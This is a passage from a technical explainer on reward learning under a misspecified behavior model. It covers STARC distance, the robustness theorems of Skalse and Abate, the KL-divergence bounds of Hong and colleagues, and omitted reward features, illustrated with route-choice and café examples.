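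The distance they use instead is called STARC, for "standardised reward comparison". It takes three steps:

1. Among all the reward functions that differ from $R$ only by potential shaping and by redistribution among next states, take the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, unless the length is zero. Call the result $s(R)$.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results:

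$$d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2)\rVert_2.$$

The first two steps remove every difference that has no effect on the ranking of policies. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. In between, it equals $\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two standardized rewards. By this formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and a right angle gives 0.71, although Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal.

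A reward of zero everywhere rates all policies equally, and it is at a distance of exactly 0.5 from every reward function that doesn't. A learner could therefore guarantee an error of at most 0.5 by ignoring the data and always returning the zero reward.

With all three routes open, the first step amounts to subtracting the average from the carrier's rewards, which leaves 3, −1 and −2. The learner misled by his indiscriminate mistakes ends up with rewards in the proportions 2, −1 and −1, at a STARC distance of 0.09. The learner given only minutes ends up with 2, −2 and 0, at a distance of 0.35. So STARC distance can measure the damage from an omitted feature just as well as the damage from a wrong behavior model, though this doesn't establish whether a theorem limits the damage from the omission.

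A small distance is useful because it limits how much someone can lose by acting on the learned reward. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the value of a policy under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its value under the learned one. For each environment there is a constant $U$ such that whenever $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) \cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

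That is, if one policy scores higher than another under the learned reward, the true loss from switching to it is at most a fixed multiple of the distance, with the loss measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. The worst-case loss also has a matching lower bound, so when the distance is large, some switch that looks better under the learned reward causes a large true loss. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. These bounds hold only for the transition function and discount factor used to compute the distance. They don't cover the 9-minute route with 50 animals, for example, because that route isn't part of the environment.

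### Tolerating an error of at most ε

Theorem 1 of Skalse and Abate's paper on sensitivity extends the lemma to allow an error of up to $\epsilon$ in the learned reward. Suppose that $f$ gives two reward functions the same policy only if their distance is zero, as the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models do. Then $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to $g$ exactly when $f$ and $g$ differ, as before, and $g = f \circ t$ for some $t$ that moves no reward function by more than $\epsilon$. So the demonstrator must always behave as the model predicts for someone whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's own.

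The words "no reward function" make this demanding. The carrier with indiscriminate mistakes behaves like a Boltzmann-rational carrier whose reward is 0.09 away from his own. Suppose instead that the road took 7 minutes and the meadow had 30 animals, so that his rewards were −6 for the motorway, −7 for the road and −98 for the meadow. If he still chose the motorway 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the learner would infer the same proportions of 2, −1 and −1. It would rate the road and the meadow equally, although the road is nearly as good as the motorway and the meadow is far worse. The distance between the inferred reward and his own would then be about 0.50. He chooses in the same way in both cases, so any guarantee that covers his behavior has to allow for the larger distance.

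Theorem 1 is nearly circular in practice. To check its condition, you need to know which reward the learner would infer from every possible demonstrator, and that is more or less what you wanted to learn from the theorem. Skalse and Abate call the resulting conditions "rather opaque" and then examine particular kinds of error, including small changes in the observed policy.

For calculating which changes are within $\epsilon$, the formula in the later, longer paper by Skalse and Abate fits the definition of STARC distance, which is half a Euclidean distance. For $\epsilon$ below 0.5, it allows a change of up to $\sin(2\arcsin \epsilon)$, or roughly $2\epsilon$, relative to the length of the reward after the first step of the STARC calculation. The sensitivity paper has $\epsilon/2$ in place of $\epsilon$, which roughly halves the permitted change.

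### A slightly wrong discount factor

All the guarantees so far assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's discount factor and the transition function. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate proved that an error in either one removes the guarantee of finding the right optimal policies (Theorem 3.7). The result for the discount factor applies to any behavior model whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping, and the result for the transition function applies to any model whose predictions stay the same when reward is redistributed among next states. All three standard models meet both conditions. However, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor and transition function would give a nearly correct reward, and they left the question for later.

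Theorem 4 of Skalse and Abate's later paper shows that any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out every guarantee with $\epsilon$ below 0.5. The theorem assumes only that the choice of action sometimes affects what happens next in the environment.

Suppose that Ana has to get to her office and can either walk straight there or stop at the café on the way. Her true reward is 1 for reaching the café and 0 for everything else. This time her discount factor is 0.90, but the learner assumes 0.91. She is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta$ = 1 and stops at the café 73% of the time, so the learner correctly infers that stopping is worth 1 more to her than walking straight to work, but more than one reward function produces that difference.

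| | Ana's true reward | Another candidate |
|---|---|---|
| home to café | 1 | −181 |
| café to office | 0 | 200 |
| home to office | 0 | 0 |
| Value of stopping, discount factor 0.91 | 1 | −181 + 0.91 × 200 = 1 |
| Value of stopping, discount factor 0.90 | 1 | −181 + 0.90 × 200 = −1 |

The two candidates differ by potential shaping with a discount factor of 0.91, so they predict the same behavior under the learner's assumptions. If the learner returns the second one, an assistant that uses it to plan Ana's morning with her real discount factor will take her straight past the café. Measured with that discount factor, the distance between the learned reward and the true one is 1, the largest possible.

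Using 0.91 for the planning as well, so that both steps contain the same error, works for Ana but not for Ben, who gets 181 for reaching the café and −200 for going on from there to the office. With a discount factor of 0.90, stopping is worth 181 − 180 = 1 to him, so he behaves exactly as Ana does. With 0.91, it is worth 181 − 182 = −1, so Ana's and Ben's rewards are a distance of 1 apart when measured with that factor. Because the learner can't tell the two people apart, whatever reward it returns must be at least 0.5 away from Ana's or Ben's.

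This explains the 0.5 in the theorem. It also means that a learner with a slightly wrong discount factor isn't guaranteed a smaller STARC error than a learner that ignores the data and returns a reward of zero.

The theorem is less damaging than it sounds because it describes the worst case. Reversing Ana's preference took a reward of 200. A reward of 100 would only have reduced the value of stopping to zero, because the error in the discount factor was only 0.01 and had to outweigh a gap of 1. With an error of 0.001, the reward would have to exceed 1,000. The words "however small" therefore hold only if rewards can be any size. If no reward in this example could be larger than 10, an error of 0.01 would change the value of stopping by at most 0.1. A learner that preferred small rewards would also choose the right candidate for Ana, but the wrong one for Ben.

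Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards might restore some guarantees, as long as the candidates still include the true reward. They prove that a nearly correct discount factor is not enough by itself. They don't show that a typical learner makes large errors, and Theorem 4 gives no estimate of how common such errors would be.

Discount factors remain a reasonable concern. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, and that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. It is also unclear what happens when people don't discount exponentially, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether an analogous theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting.

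### A slightly wrong transition function

Theorem 5 likewise shows that any error in the transition function, even for a single action in a single state, rules out every guarantee with $\epsilon$ below 0.5. Here the ambiguity comes from moving reward among the possible next states.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a walker on a slippery grid. When he tries to go right, he moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. One reward function gives him 1 for any of these moves, and another gives him −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Moves to the left have the opposite rewards, and straight moves up or down have none. Trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both reward functions, so he behaves the same under either. But if the learner's model wrongly assumes that the ground isn't slippery, every attempt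 to go right should end in the straight move, so the first reward function favors going right and the second favors going left.

This kind of mistake is easy to make because the transition function has to describe what really happens after each action, including when the action goes wrong. As with the discount factor, however, the theorem allows for strange rewards. The walker would have to like slipping to the right but dislike moving there directly.

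### Which error each theorem is about

| Result | Where the learner is wrong | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 3.1 | how often a Boltzmann demonstrator makes each mistake | the optimal policies are still right if optimal actions are the most likely |
| Theorem 3.2 | the temperature parameter | the whole ranking is still right |
| Theorem 3.3 | anything about an optimal demonstrator | no guarantee |
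| Theorem 3.4 | the entropy weight | the whole ranking is still right |
| Theorem 1 (2024) | any part of the behavior model | error at most $\epsilon$ if the demonstrator always acts like someone with a nearby reward |
| Theorems 3.7 and 4 (2024) | the discount factor | no guarantee below 0.5 |
| Theorems 3.7 and 5 (2024) | the transition function | no guarantee below 0.5 |

In every row of the table, the error is in the step from reward to behavior, and the learner could have returned the true reward. No row covers a wrong prior or an omitted feature.

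More recent papers also use "misspecified" for different errors. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), it means that the learner's set of policies doesn't include the expert's, as when a robot can't move the way its teacher does. The learner doesn't know the true reward, but the theory explicitly assumes that this reward belongs to the learner's class of reward functions.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes behavioral from statistical misspecification. Behavioral misspecification, the error Skalse and Abate study, means the observed policy didn't come from the assumed decision model. Statistical misspecification means the learner's classes of policies or Q-functions can't represent what they are supposed to estimate. The paper's error bounds apply within the maximal-entropy model. If that model is wrong, the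 method still has a well-defined reward to estimate, but that reward may not be the demonstrator's.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) responds to the negative results by avoiding a fixed behavior model. It proposes learning how to infer reward directly from behavior, using examples from tasks where the reward is already known.

An appendix to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to extending Theorem 1. The paper represents reward functions by a parameter vector $\theta$ and requires the learned reward to work under new transition functions. The appendix drops the assumption that the expert follows the behavior model exactly, and assumes only that the model explains the expert's behavior with a parameter vector close to the true one. The paper's guarantees then still hold, with larger constants and some bias.

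A wrong temperature again only rescales the reward, but the paper requires the rescaled vector to stay within the learner's limit on the length of $\theta$. If the carrier's learner assumed $\beta$ = 0.1, for example, it would need weights of −10 per minute and −30 per animal, which it could not return if it capped the size of its weights at 5.

If omitting a feature leaves no $\theta$ that expresses the expert's reward, the requirement of a nearby reward doesn't cover him, even if some expressible reward comes close to explaining what he does. The appendix measures "nearby" from $\theta^{\mathrm{E}}$, the expert's true parameters, which don't exist in this case.

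## When a small error in the behavior model gives a small error in the reward

Skalse and Abate require their conditions to hold for every reward function a demonstrator might have, so a single bad case rules out a guarantee. But no behavior model will be perfect, and anyone improving one wants to know whether the learned reward will improve too. Hong and colleagues, who ran the landing game experiment, prove one discouraging theorem and one encouraging theorem about this.

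They describe a reward function by parameters $\theta$, such as the weights on its features. The true parameters are $\theta^*$, the learner returns the maximum-likelihood estimate $\tilde\theta$, and the error is the squared distance $\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$. They don't measure how much someone loses by acting on the learned reward, because they can't bound that loss without knowing where the reward will be used. There are always new environments whose dynamics amplify a small disagreement between two rewards.

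### Measuring the error in the behavior model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a distribution $q$ predicts choices that really follow a distribution $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

It is zero when the two are the same and infinite when $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows.

Suppose the carrier has two routes, neither with any animals, and one is a minute shorter. Each minute lowers his reward by 1 and his $\beta$ is 1, so he takes the shorter route 73.1% of the time. A learner that assumes $\beta$ = 2 would predict 88.1% for someone with the same reward. The KL divergence between the carrier's choice probabilities and the predicted ones is 0.083.

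Hong and colleagues use two versions of this measure. The worst-case divergence is the largest value over all states and all reward parameters. The average divergence uses only the true parameters and is averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

### A nearly perfect model that misleads the learner

Their discouraging result is Theorem 2. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model, any dataset and any positive $\varepsilon$, there is a demonstrator whose worst-case divergence from the model is below $\varepsilon$, but for whom the squared error between the learner's estimate and the true parameters is more than half the largest possible. The theorem requires every recorded action to be the demonstrator's most likely one, so the error doesn't come from the demonstrator acting out of character.

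In an example from the paper's appendix, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ determines which end of the range the demonstrator prefers. The true $\theta$ is near 0, but the demonstrator overvalues a tiny interval around one action near 1, which multiplies the probability density there by a billion. The learner sees that one action and infers that $\theta$ is near 1.

If the interval is $10^{-15}$ wide, the demonstrator picks a number from it less than once in a million tries, and the divergence from the learner's model is about 0.00001. The recorded action is "most likely" only in the sense that the density peaks there. Someone who watched this demonstrator make a thousand choices would almost certainly see only ordinary ones and correctly infer a $\theta$ near 0.

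Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their construction is adversarial and that the dataset may not be representative of the demonstrator. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every dataset, but it doesn't show that a learner with plenty of typical data risks a large error in the reward.

### A reward error in proportion to the model error

The encouraging result is Theorem 3, which bounds the expected squared error by a multiple of the average divergence:

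$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi^*$ is how the demonstrator actually turns rewards into behavior, and $\tilde\pi$ is the learner's model of it. The theorem assumes that both are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, meaning that along any straight line through parameter space, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward, with a second derivative of at most $-c$. The likelihood then has a single peak, and $c$ measures how sharp it is.

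The published proof has a gap. Its last step drops a term on the grounds that it is a KL divergence and so can't be negative. But the actions in that term come from a different policy than a KL divergence would require, so it can be negative after all. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound and needs only the learner's model to be log-concave:

1. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average of $-\ln\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta)$ over the demonstrator's real choices. The learner returns the $\tilde\theta$ that minimizes it.
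2. Because of the curvature, $L(\theta^*)$ exceeds this minimum by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$.
3. $L(\theta)$ equals the average KL divergence between the demonstrator and the model at $\theta$, plus a constant. The divergence at $\tilde\theta$ can't be negative, so $L(\theta^*)$ exceeds the minimum by at most the divergence at $\theta^*$.

Steps 2 and 3 together give the bound.

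For the carrier with two routes, the learner that assumes $\beta$ = 2 infers a cost of 0.5 per minute instead of 1, a squared error of 0.25. If it considers only costs between 0 and 1, then $c$ is 0.42 and the theorem gives a useful bound of 0.39 on the squared error. If the routes differ by four minutes, the learner makes the same error, but the bound rises to about 5, which is useless because no two costs between 0 and 1 can have a squared error above 1. The bound rises because the carrier now takes the shorter route 98.2% of the time, which makes the likelihood nearly flat and $c$ tiny. Considering a wider range of costs also shrinks $c$. With no limit on the cost, no positive $c$ works, even for this simple Boltzmann model.

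### When log-concavity fails

Hong and colleagues' intuition for the condition is that, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. The condition can fail in simple settings, even though it sounds like common sense. In their counterexample, a three-by-three grid, going up from the center is best when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

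The condition also rules out partial identifiability. If two parameter settings gave the same policy, every action would have to be more probable at the midpoint than at either end, which is impossible because the probabilities sum to one. Read literally, the condition applies to each state separately, so the choices in any one state would have to determine every parameter. The carrier's choices on motorway-or-road days give no information about how he weighs animals, so a learner with both features fails the condition. But the argument above needs the curvature only on average over the states he visits, and a mix of both kinds of day provides that as long as the weights are bounded.

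### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Theorem 3 takes the divergence as given. Two corollaries bound it for particular biases, when both the demonstrator and the learner's model follow the maximal causal entropy formula with an entropy weight of 1. In Corollary 4, the demonstrator has false beliefs about the environment's dynamics:

$$\text{average divergence} \;\le\; \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

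where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest size of any reward and $\Delta_P$ is the largest total difference between the two sets of transition probabilities for any one action. In Corollary 5, the demonstrator is myopic, with a discount factor $\gamma^*$ where the learner assumes $\tilde\gamma$:

$$\text{average divergence} \;\le\; \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,\lvert\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*\rvert.$$

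So a nearly correct discount factor should give a nearly correct reward. This need not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem that any error in the discount factor rules out every guarantee below 0.5, because their theorem uses two things that Hong and colleagues exclude or penalize.

One is ambiguity. Ana's true reward and the candidate with −181 and 200 give the same policy under the learner's model, so log-concavity can't hold on a set of rewards that contains both and the line between them. The other is rewards of unlimited size. Ben, whose rewards are 181 and −200, stops at the café 73% of the time, but a learner with a discount factor of 0.91 would expect someone with his reward to stop 27% of the time. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor produces a divergence of 0.46. Corollary 5 accounts for this through $R_{\max}$, which is about 200 times larger for Ben than for someone whose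 rewards never exceed 1.

### What the experiments tested

Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the behavior model affect the inferred reward in settings where the learner had to learn only one number. In three eight-by-four gridworlds, that number was the reward for reaching a goal, and its true value was 3. The agent had to avoid lava, could settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1, and slipped in an unintended direction on 30% of its moves. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the dangerous goal too readily, while others discounted the future too heavily and settled for the waypoint.

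In all three grids, small divergences came with small reward errors. In one grid, both the reward error and the divergence rose especially fast as the demonstrator's belief about slipping got worse. The divergence was therefore a better guide to the reward error than how wrong the belief was.

The Lunar Lander game has continuous states and actions, and the learner again had to infer the position of the landing pad. One simulated demonstrator misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft, and another had stopped training early. The same pattern held for both and for the policy cloned from the ten volunteers, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways.

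In that last test, the learner's best model was the clone itself, a perfect model of a kind that is never available for real people. The results from slightly less accurate models are more informative, and they showed no sign that a small error in the model could ruin the estimate.

These results are encouraging for biases that were not designed to fool the learner. But the experiments didn't check log-concavity directly, and they involved only one unknown number in a short range, which allows little of the ambiguity that makes larger problems hard.

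### Why small perturbations defeat every continuous model

Skalse and Abate also study small errors in behavior but reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They call $g$ a $\delta$-perturbation of the learner's model $f$ if the two models differ but, for every reward function, give policies at most $\delta$ apart. Their Theorem 2 covers the perturbations that produce only policies $f$ can also produce. It states that the reward error stays within $\epsilon$ for all of them if and only if any two rewards more than $\epsilon$ apart give policies more than $\delta$ apart under $f$.

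To see why this is necessary, suppose two very different rewards give policies within $\delta$ of each other, and everyone behaves as $f$ predicts, except that people with the first reward act like people with the second, and vice versa. This behavior is a $\delta$-perturbation of $f$, and the learner mistakes each group for the other.

Their Theorem 3 shows that under STARC distance no continuous behavior model passes this test for any $\epsilon$ below 1 and any positive $\delta$. A model is continuous if a small enough change in the reward always gives a small change in the policy, as in the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models. The proof uses a reward and its negative. As both shrink toward zero, their STARC distance stays at 1, while their policies become almost identical.

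Suppose the carrier barely cares about time, so each extra minute lowers his reward by only 0.01. If two routes differ by one minute, he would take the shorter one 50.25% of the time. If a slight habit lowers this to 49.75%, a Boltzmann learner with the correct $\beta$ infers that he prefers longer trips.

Skalse and Abate show that excluding tiny rewards by setting a minimum length doesn't help, because potential shaping can make a reward as long as you like without affecting anyone's choices. With a discount factor of 0.90, someone who loses 179.99 on the way into the café and gains 200 on the way out values the stop at 0.01. Someone who loses 180.01 instead values it at −0.01. Both people choose almost at random even though their rewards are large.

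### Why the two sets of theorems disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how each pair of theorems measures the error in the reward. Here are two errors from the examples above:

| Error | True cost per minute | Learned cost | Squared parameter distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learner assumes $\beta$ = 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A habit shifts an almost indifferent carrier | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 |

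The first error is large in parameter distance but doesn't harm the ranking of routes, while the second reverses the ranking even though the parameters hardly move. With costs limited to between −1 and 1, the bound from Hong and colleagues on the squared error in the second case is 0.0005, and the actual value is 0.0004. Their theorem and the one by Skalse and Abate both hold for this carrier.

The better measure depends on how the learned reward will be used. On the two routes this carrier drives, taking the longer one lowers his true reward by only 0.01, so parameter distance is a fair measure of the harm. But if someone used the learned reward to choose between a direct route and a detour of a thousand extra minutes, they would choose the detour, which would lower the true reward by 10.

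For the Boltzmann learner, a small error in the behavior model does give a small error in the reward if we set a minimum and a maximum on the reward's length after the first step of the STARC calculation, which removes potential shaping, rather than on its raw length. Among the rewards within these bounds, the pairs at least $\epsilon$ apart form a closed and bounded set once shaping is removed, so some pair has the closest policies, and even those differ by a positive amount. Any perturbation smaller than that amount keeps the error below $\epsilon$, provided some reward within the bounds still explains the behavior. The minimum excludes people who hardly care, and the maximum excludes people who care so much that they almost always take the best action, which leaves little evidence of how they compare the others. We can't tell from this argument how small the perturbation has to be, and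 it could be very small.

The bound from Hong and colleagues concerns one demonstrator, in the states that demonstrator visits, whereas the perturbation theorems cover every reward function. Skalse and Abate describe an intermediate case, in which the true reward very probably belongs to some set of likely rewards and the learner picks from that set whenever it can. Robustness on that set then gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

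They also criticize Hong and colleagues' earlier paper for assuming that only one reward fits the data best, which is usually false, and for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined. The first criticism is hard to answer. On the second, Hong and colleagues provide a counterexample but don't establish how often log-concavity holds for real people.

### When the model is wrong in kind

A bound that grows with the divergence guarantees little when the behavior model is far off. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with a range of biases, including short planning horizons, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. When a Bayesian learner assumed that these demonstrators were Boltzmann-rational, its posterior probability for the true reward could fall below its prior. In one of their gridworlds, a short-sighted agent heads for a nearby reward because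 a better one is beyond its planning horizon, and the learner infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the better one.

In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, Chan and colleagues found that a short-sighted driver revealed much more about its reward than a far-sighted one when the learner had the correct model of each. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever its preferred speed, so the learner gained almost nothing from watching it. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed. In many of their smaller simulated problems, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than assuming Boltzmann-rationality, which fits the hopeful view that a partly correct model is worth having.

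Viano and colleagues (2021) studied incorrect environment dynamics and proposed an algorithm that, according to Skalse and Abate, is meant to be more robust to them. The worst-case theorem about transition functions doesn't rule out such improvements, because an algorithm can do better in typical cases without guaranteeing a small error for every reward function.

Learners can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging and higher prices.

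They prove that such mistakes cancel out on average in one setting. If the person would choose the same option from their own list or the robot's, and the two lists are equally likely to be swapped, the expected harm is zero because swapping them turns each loss into an equal gain. A particular mistake can still do harm. In their simulations, the median harm was zero for every type of mistake, but some losses were very large when the best option was only on the robot's list and each list had options missing from the other. They also simulated a person who thinks every demonstration has to end at the goal. This person never considers a path that avoids the lava altogether, so they demonstrate a long path that crosses some of it, and the robot learns a badly wrong reward.

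In the carrier example, a single false belief can do this. Suppose the motorway is closed but the learner assumes it is open. The carrier takes the road 73.1% of the time and the meadow otherwise. To a learner with both features and the correct $\beta$, he appears to pass up the fastest route every day, and the likelihood keeps rising as the learner gives larger positive weights to both minutes and animals. The learner infers that he enjoys long trips and disturbing animals, when he dislikes both. Its behavior model is wrong only about the motorway, but the KL divergence is 3.7, about 45 times the divergence from doubling $\beta$ in the two-route example.

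## Why these theorems assume the true reward can be represented

The theorems in the last two sections all assume that the learner could have returned the true reward. They therefore don't cover a carrier who minds disturbing animals if his learner records only minutes. This assumption is easy to miss because the papers make it in their definitions and notation rather than in the theorems people quote.

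### Where each paper makes the assumption

Skalse and Abate define $\epsilon$-robustness relative to a set of allowed rewards, $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$, which can contain all or only some of the reward functions on the learner's states and actions. They assume that the true reward is in $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ and that the learner returns a reward in $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$. The four conditions therefore apply only to rewards in this set, and both the learner's model $f$ and the real process $g$ are functions from $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ to policies.

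They allow a smaller set because we often know something about the reward in advance, for example that it can't depend on certain features of the environment. If we're wrong about this, the definition no longer applies. For a learner that records only minutes, $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ is the set of rewards $-w$ per minute, and the carrier's reward of −1 per minute and −3 per animal isn't in it. $g$ is therefore undefined at his reward, so the definition doesn't count the learner as failing on him.

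Hong and colleagues describe every reward by parameters $\theta$ from a set $\Theta$, and they write the demonstrator's policy as a function of the same parameters. Their Assumption 1 is that only the true parameters $\theta^*$ best fit the data under the demonstrator's real policy function. They call this "rather strong" and defend it as a way to set aside partial identifiability. The assumption also requires the true reward to have parameters in $\Theta$.

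Their proof depends on this assumption because it bounds the distance between $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ by evaluating the learner's likelihood at $\theta^*$. No such $\theta^*$ exists for the carrier and the minutes-only learner. The experiments satisfy the assumption by design. In the gridworlds, for example, the learner searched 64 values between 1 and 4 for a reward whose true value was 3.

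Assuming that the true reward can be represented is reasonable in a paper about behavior models. If the learner had the wrong behavior model and also lacked a feature, it would be hard to tell how much of the error in the learned reward came from the behavior model.

### Shrinking the set of allowed rewards

In their first paper, Skalse and Abate conclude that their results are largely unaffected when the rewards must belong to a smaller set, and they mention weighted sums of features as a common case. They do not prove that a short feature list does little harm, though their conclusion could easily be read that way.

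The result is Theorem 4.1, which reappears with a proof as Theorem 82 in the longer 2024 paper by Skalse and Abate. It makes two claims:

- If $f$ is robust to $g$ on the set of all rewards, it is also robust to $g$ on $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$, unless $f$ and $g$ are identical there.
- If $f$ is robust to $g$ on $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$, it is robust on the set of all rewards to some $g'$ that agrees with $g$ on $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$. The exception is when $f$ gives the same policy to rewards that aren't equivalent.

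Both claims are about demonstrators whose true reward is in $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$. To extend a guarantee from $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ to all rewards, the proof sets $g'$ equal to $g$ inside $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ and equal to $f$ outside it. Under this construction, a demonstrator whose reward is outside the set behaves exactly as the learner's model predicts for that reward, and the learner can return rewards from outside the set. Neither claim covers a learner with an omitted feature, which has to explain a demonstrator whose true reward is outside $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ using only rewards inside it.

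By Theorem 83 in the same paper, the same two claims hold for errors of up to $\epsilon$, except that extending a guarantee to all rewards doubles the permitted error to $2\epsilon$. For the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models, the permitted error stays at $\epsilon$ when it is measured by STARC distance, because two rewards that give the same policy are then at distance zero.

The claim that robustness carries over to any smaller set isn't quite right, even for true rewards inside $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$. The proof assumes that if $f$ can produce all of $g$'s policies using every reward, it can also produce $g$'s policies on $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ using only rewards in $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$. Suppose the carrier has a fourth route, a clear road that takes 12 minutes, and he takes the motorway 85% of the time and each of the other routes 5% of the time. By Theorem 3.1, an unrestricted Boltzmann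 learner is guaranteed to find the motorway best. A learner restricted to weights on minutes and animals has both features that matter, but it can't reproduce this behavior. It would have to rate the 10-minute and 12-minute roads equally, which requires a weight of zero on minutes, and it would then rate the 10-minute road as highly as the motorway.

The damage here is small because the maximum-likelihood weights, about −0.57 per minute and −1.67 per animal, still rank the motorway first, although Theorem 3.1 no longer guarantees this. A wrong temperature parameter does not cause this problem for weighted sums with unlimited weights, because rescaling a weighted sum gives another weighted sum.

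Restricting the rewards can also help us gain a guarantee, but any reward we exclude might be the demonstrator's true one. Skalse and Abate point out that their negative theorem about discount factors may no longer apply if only one transition can have a nonzero reward. In the café example, this restriction would keep Ana's true reward and exclude the misleading candidate, but it would also exclude Ben's true reward.

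The high-probability version of their framework has the same limitation. If there is a 30% chance that the carrier minds disturbing animals, a guarantee for rewards that depend only on minutes covers at most the other 70%, and it does not bound the harm in the cases it leaves out.

### Behavior that the model cannot produce

The image condition requires that the learner's model can produce every policy the learner might observe. It is named after the image of a function, which is the set of its possible outputs. Skalse and Abate give the example of a model that always predicts a single action in each state. If the demonstrator sometimes varies their choice in a state, no reward function satisfies $f(R_H) = g(R^\star)$, and the learner's output depends on details of the algorithm that the theory doesn't cover.

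Skalse and Abate think the condition matters little in one common case. A Boltzmann learner's model gives every action a positive probability, so it can't exactly fit the behavior of someone who never takes a certain action. They expect most sensible algorithms to treat that action as very rare, which seems right because the model can bring its probability as close to zero as you like.

An omitted feature can violate the condition by much more. The minutes-only learner needs a cost of 1 per minute to explain the motorway-or-road days and −0.5 to explain the road-or-meadow days. No single cost brings both predictions within 30 percentage points of the truth.

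However, an omitted feature doesn't always break the image condition. If the learner sees only road-or-meadow days, a cost of −0.5 per minute explains the carrier's behavior perfectly, because it makes the road better than the meadow by 1, which is the true difference.

Two rewards that give the same Boltzmann policy in an environment rank all policies there in the same order. So if the Boltzmann model is correct and the learner reproduces the carrier's policy exactly, the learned reward must rank every policy in that environment correctly, even if it lacks a feature. With a correct Boltzmann model and unlimited data, an omitted feature either violates the image condition or leaves the ranking intact in the environment where the learner observed the carrier. This conclusion assumes that the learner's states include everything the true reward depends on.

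The ranking can still be wrong elsewhere. The reward that the learner inferred for the carrier is now higher for longer trips, so the learner would choose a clear 20-minute road over a clear 10-minute one.

### Treating the omitted feature as odd behavior

We could bring the carrier back within the theorems' scope by saying that he values only minutes and that his reluctance to drive through the meadow is a quirk of his behavior. The true reward would then be −1 per minute, which the learner can express, and the missing feature would become an error in the behavior model.

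To apply the bound from Hong and colleagues, we need to say how this carrier would behave for any cost $w$ per minute. The simplest choice is to leave the motorway-or-road days unchanged and subtract 3 from the appeal of the meadow:

$$P(\text{motorway over road}) = \sigma(4w), \qquad P(\text{meadow over road}) = \sigma(2w - 3).$$

At $w = 1$ these give 98.2% and 26.9%, so this account predicts his choices on both kinds of day as well as the true one does, and no amount of such data could rule it out.

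Suppose the learner considers costs between 0 and 1 and sees equal numbers of the two kinds of day. Its model has no quirk, so it predicts $\sigma(2w)$ for the meadow. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. On motorway-or-road days, the learner's model at $w = 1$ is exactly right, and the KL divergence is 0. On road-or-meadow days it predicts 88.1% for the meadow where the truth is 26.9%, and the divergence is 1.01. The average is 0.50.
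2. The theorem needs one curvature constant $c$ that works for both the carrier's policy and the learner's model, in every state. The flattest case is the carrier's choice about the meadow at $w = 0$, where the curvature is $4\,\sigma(-3)\,(1-\sigma(-3)) \approx 0.18$.
3. The bound on the squared error is $\tfrac{2}{c}$ times the average divergence, or about 5.6.

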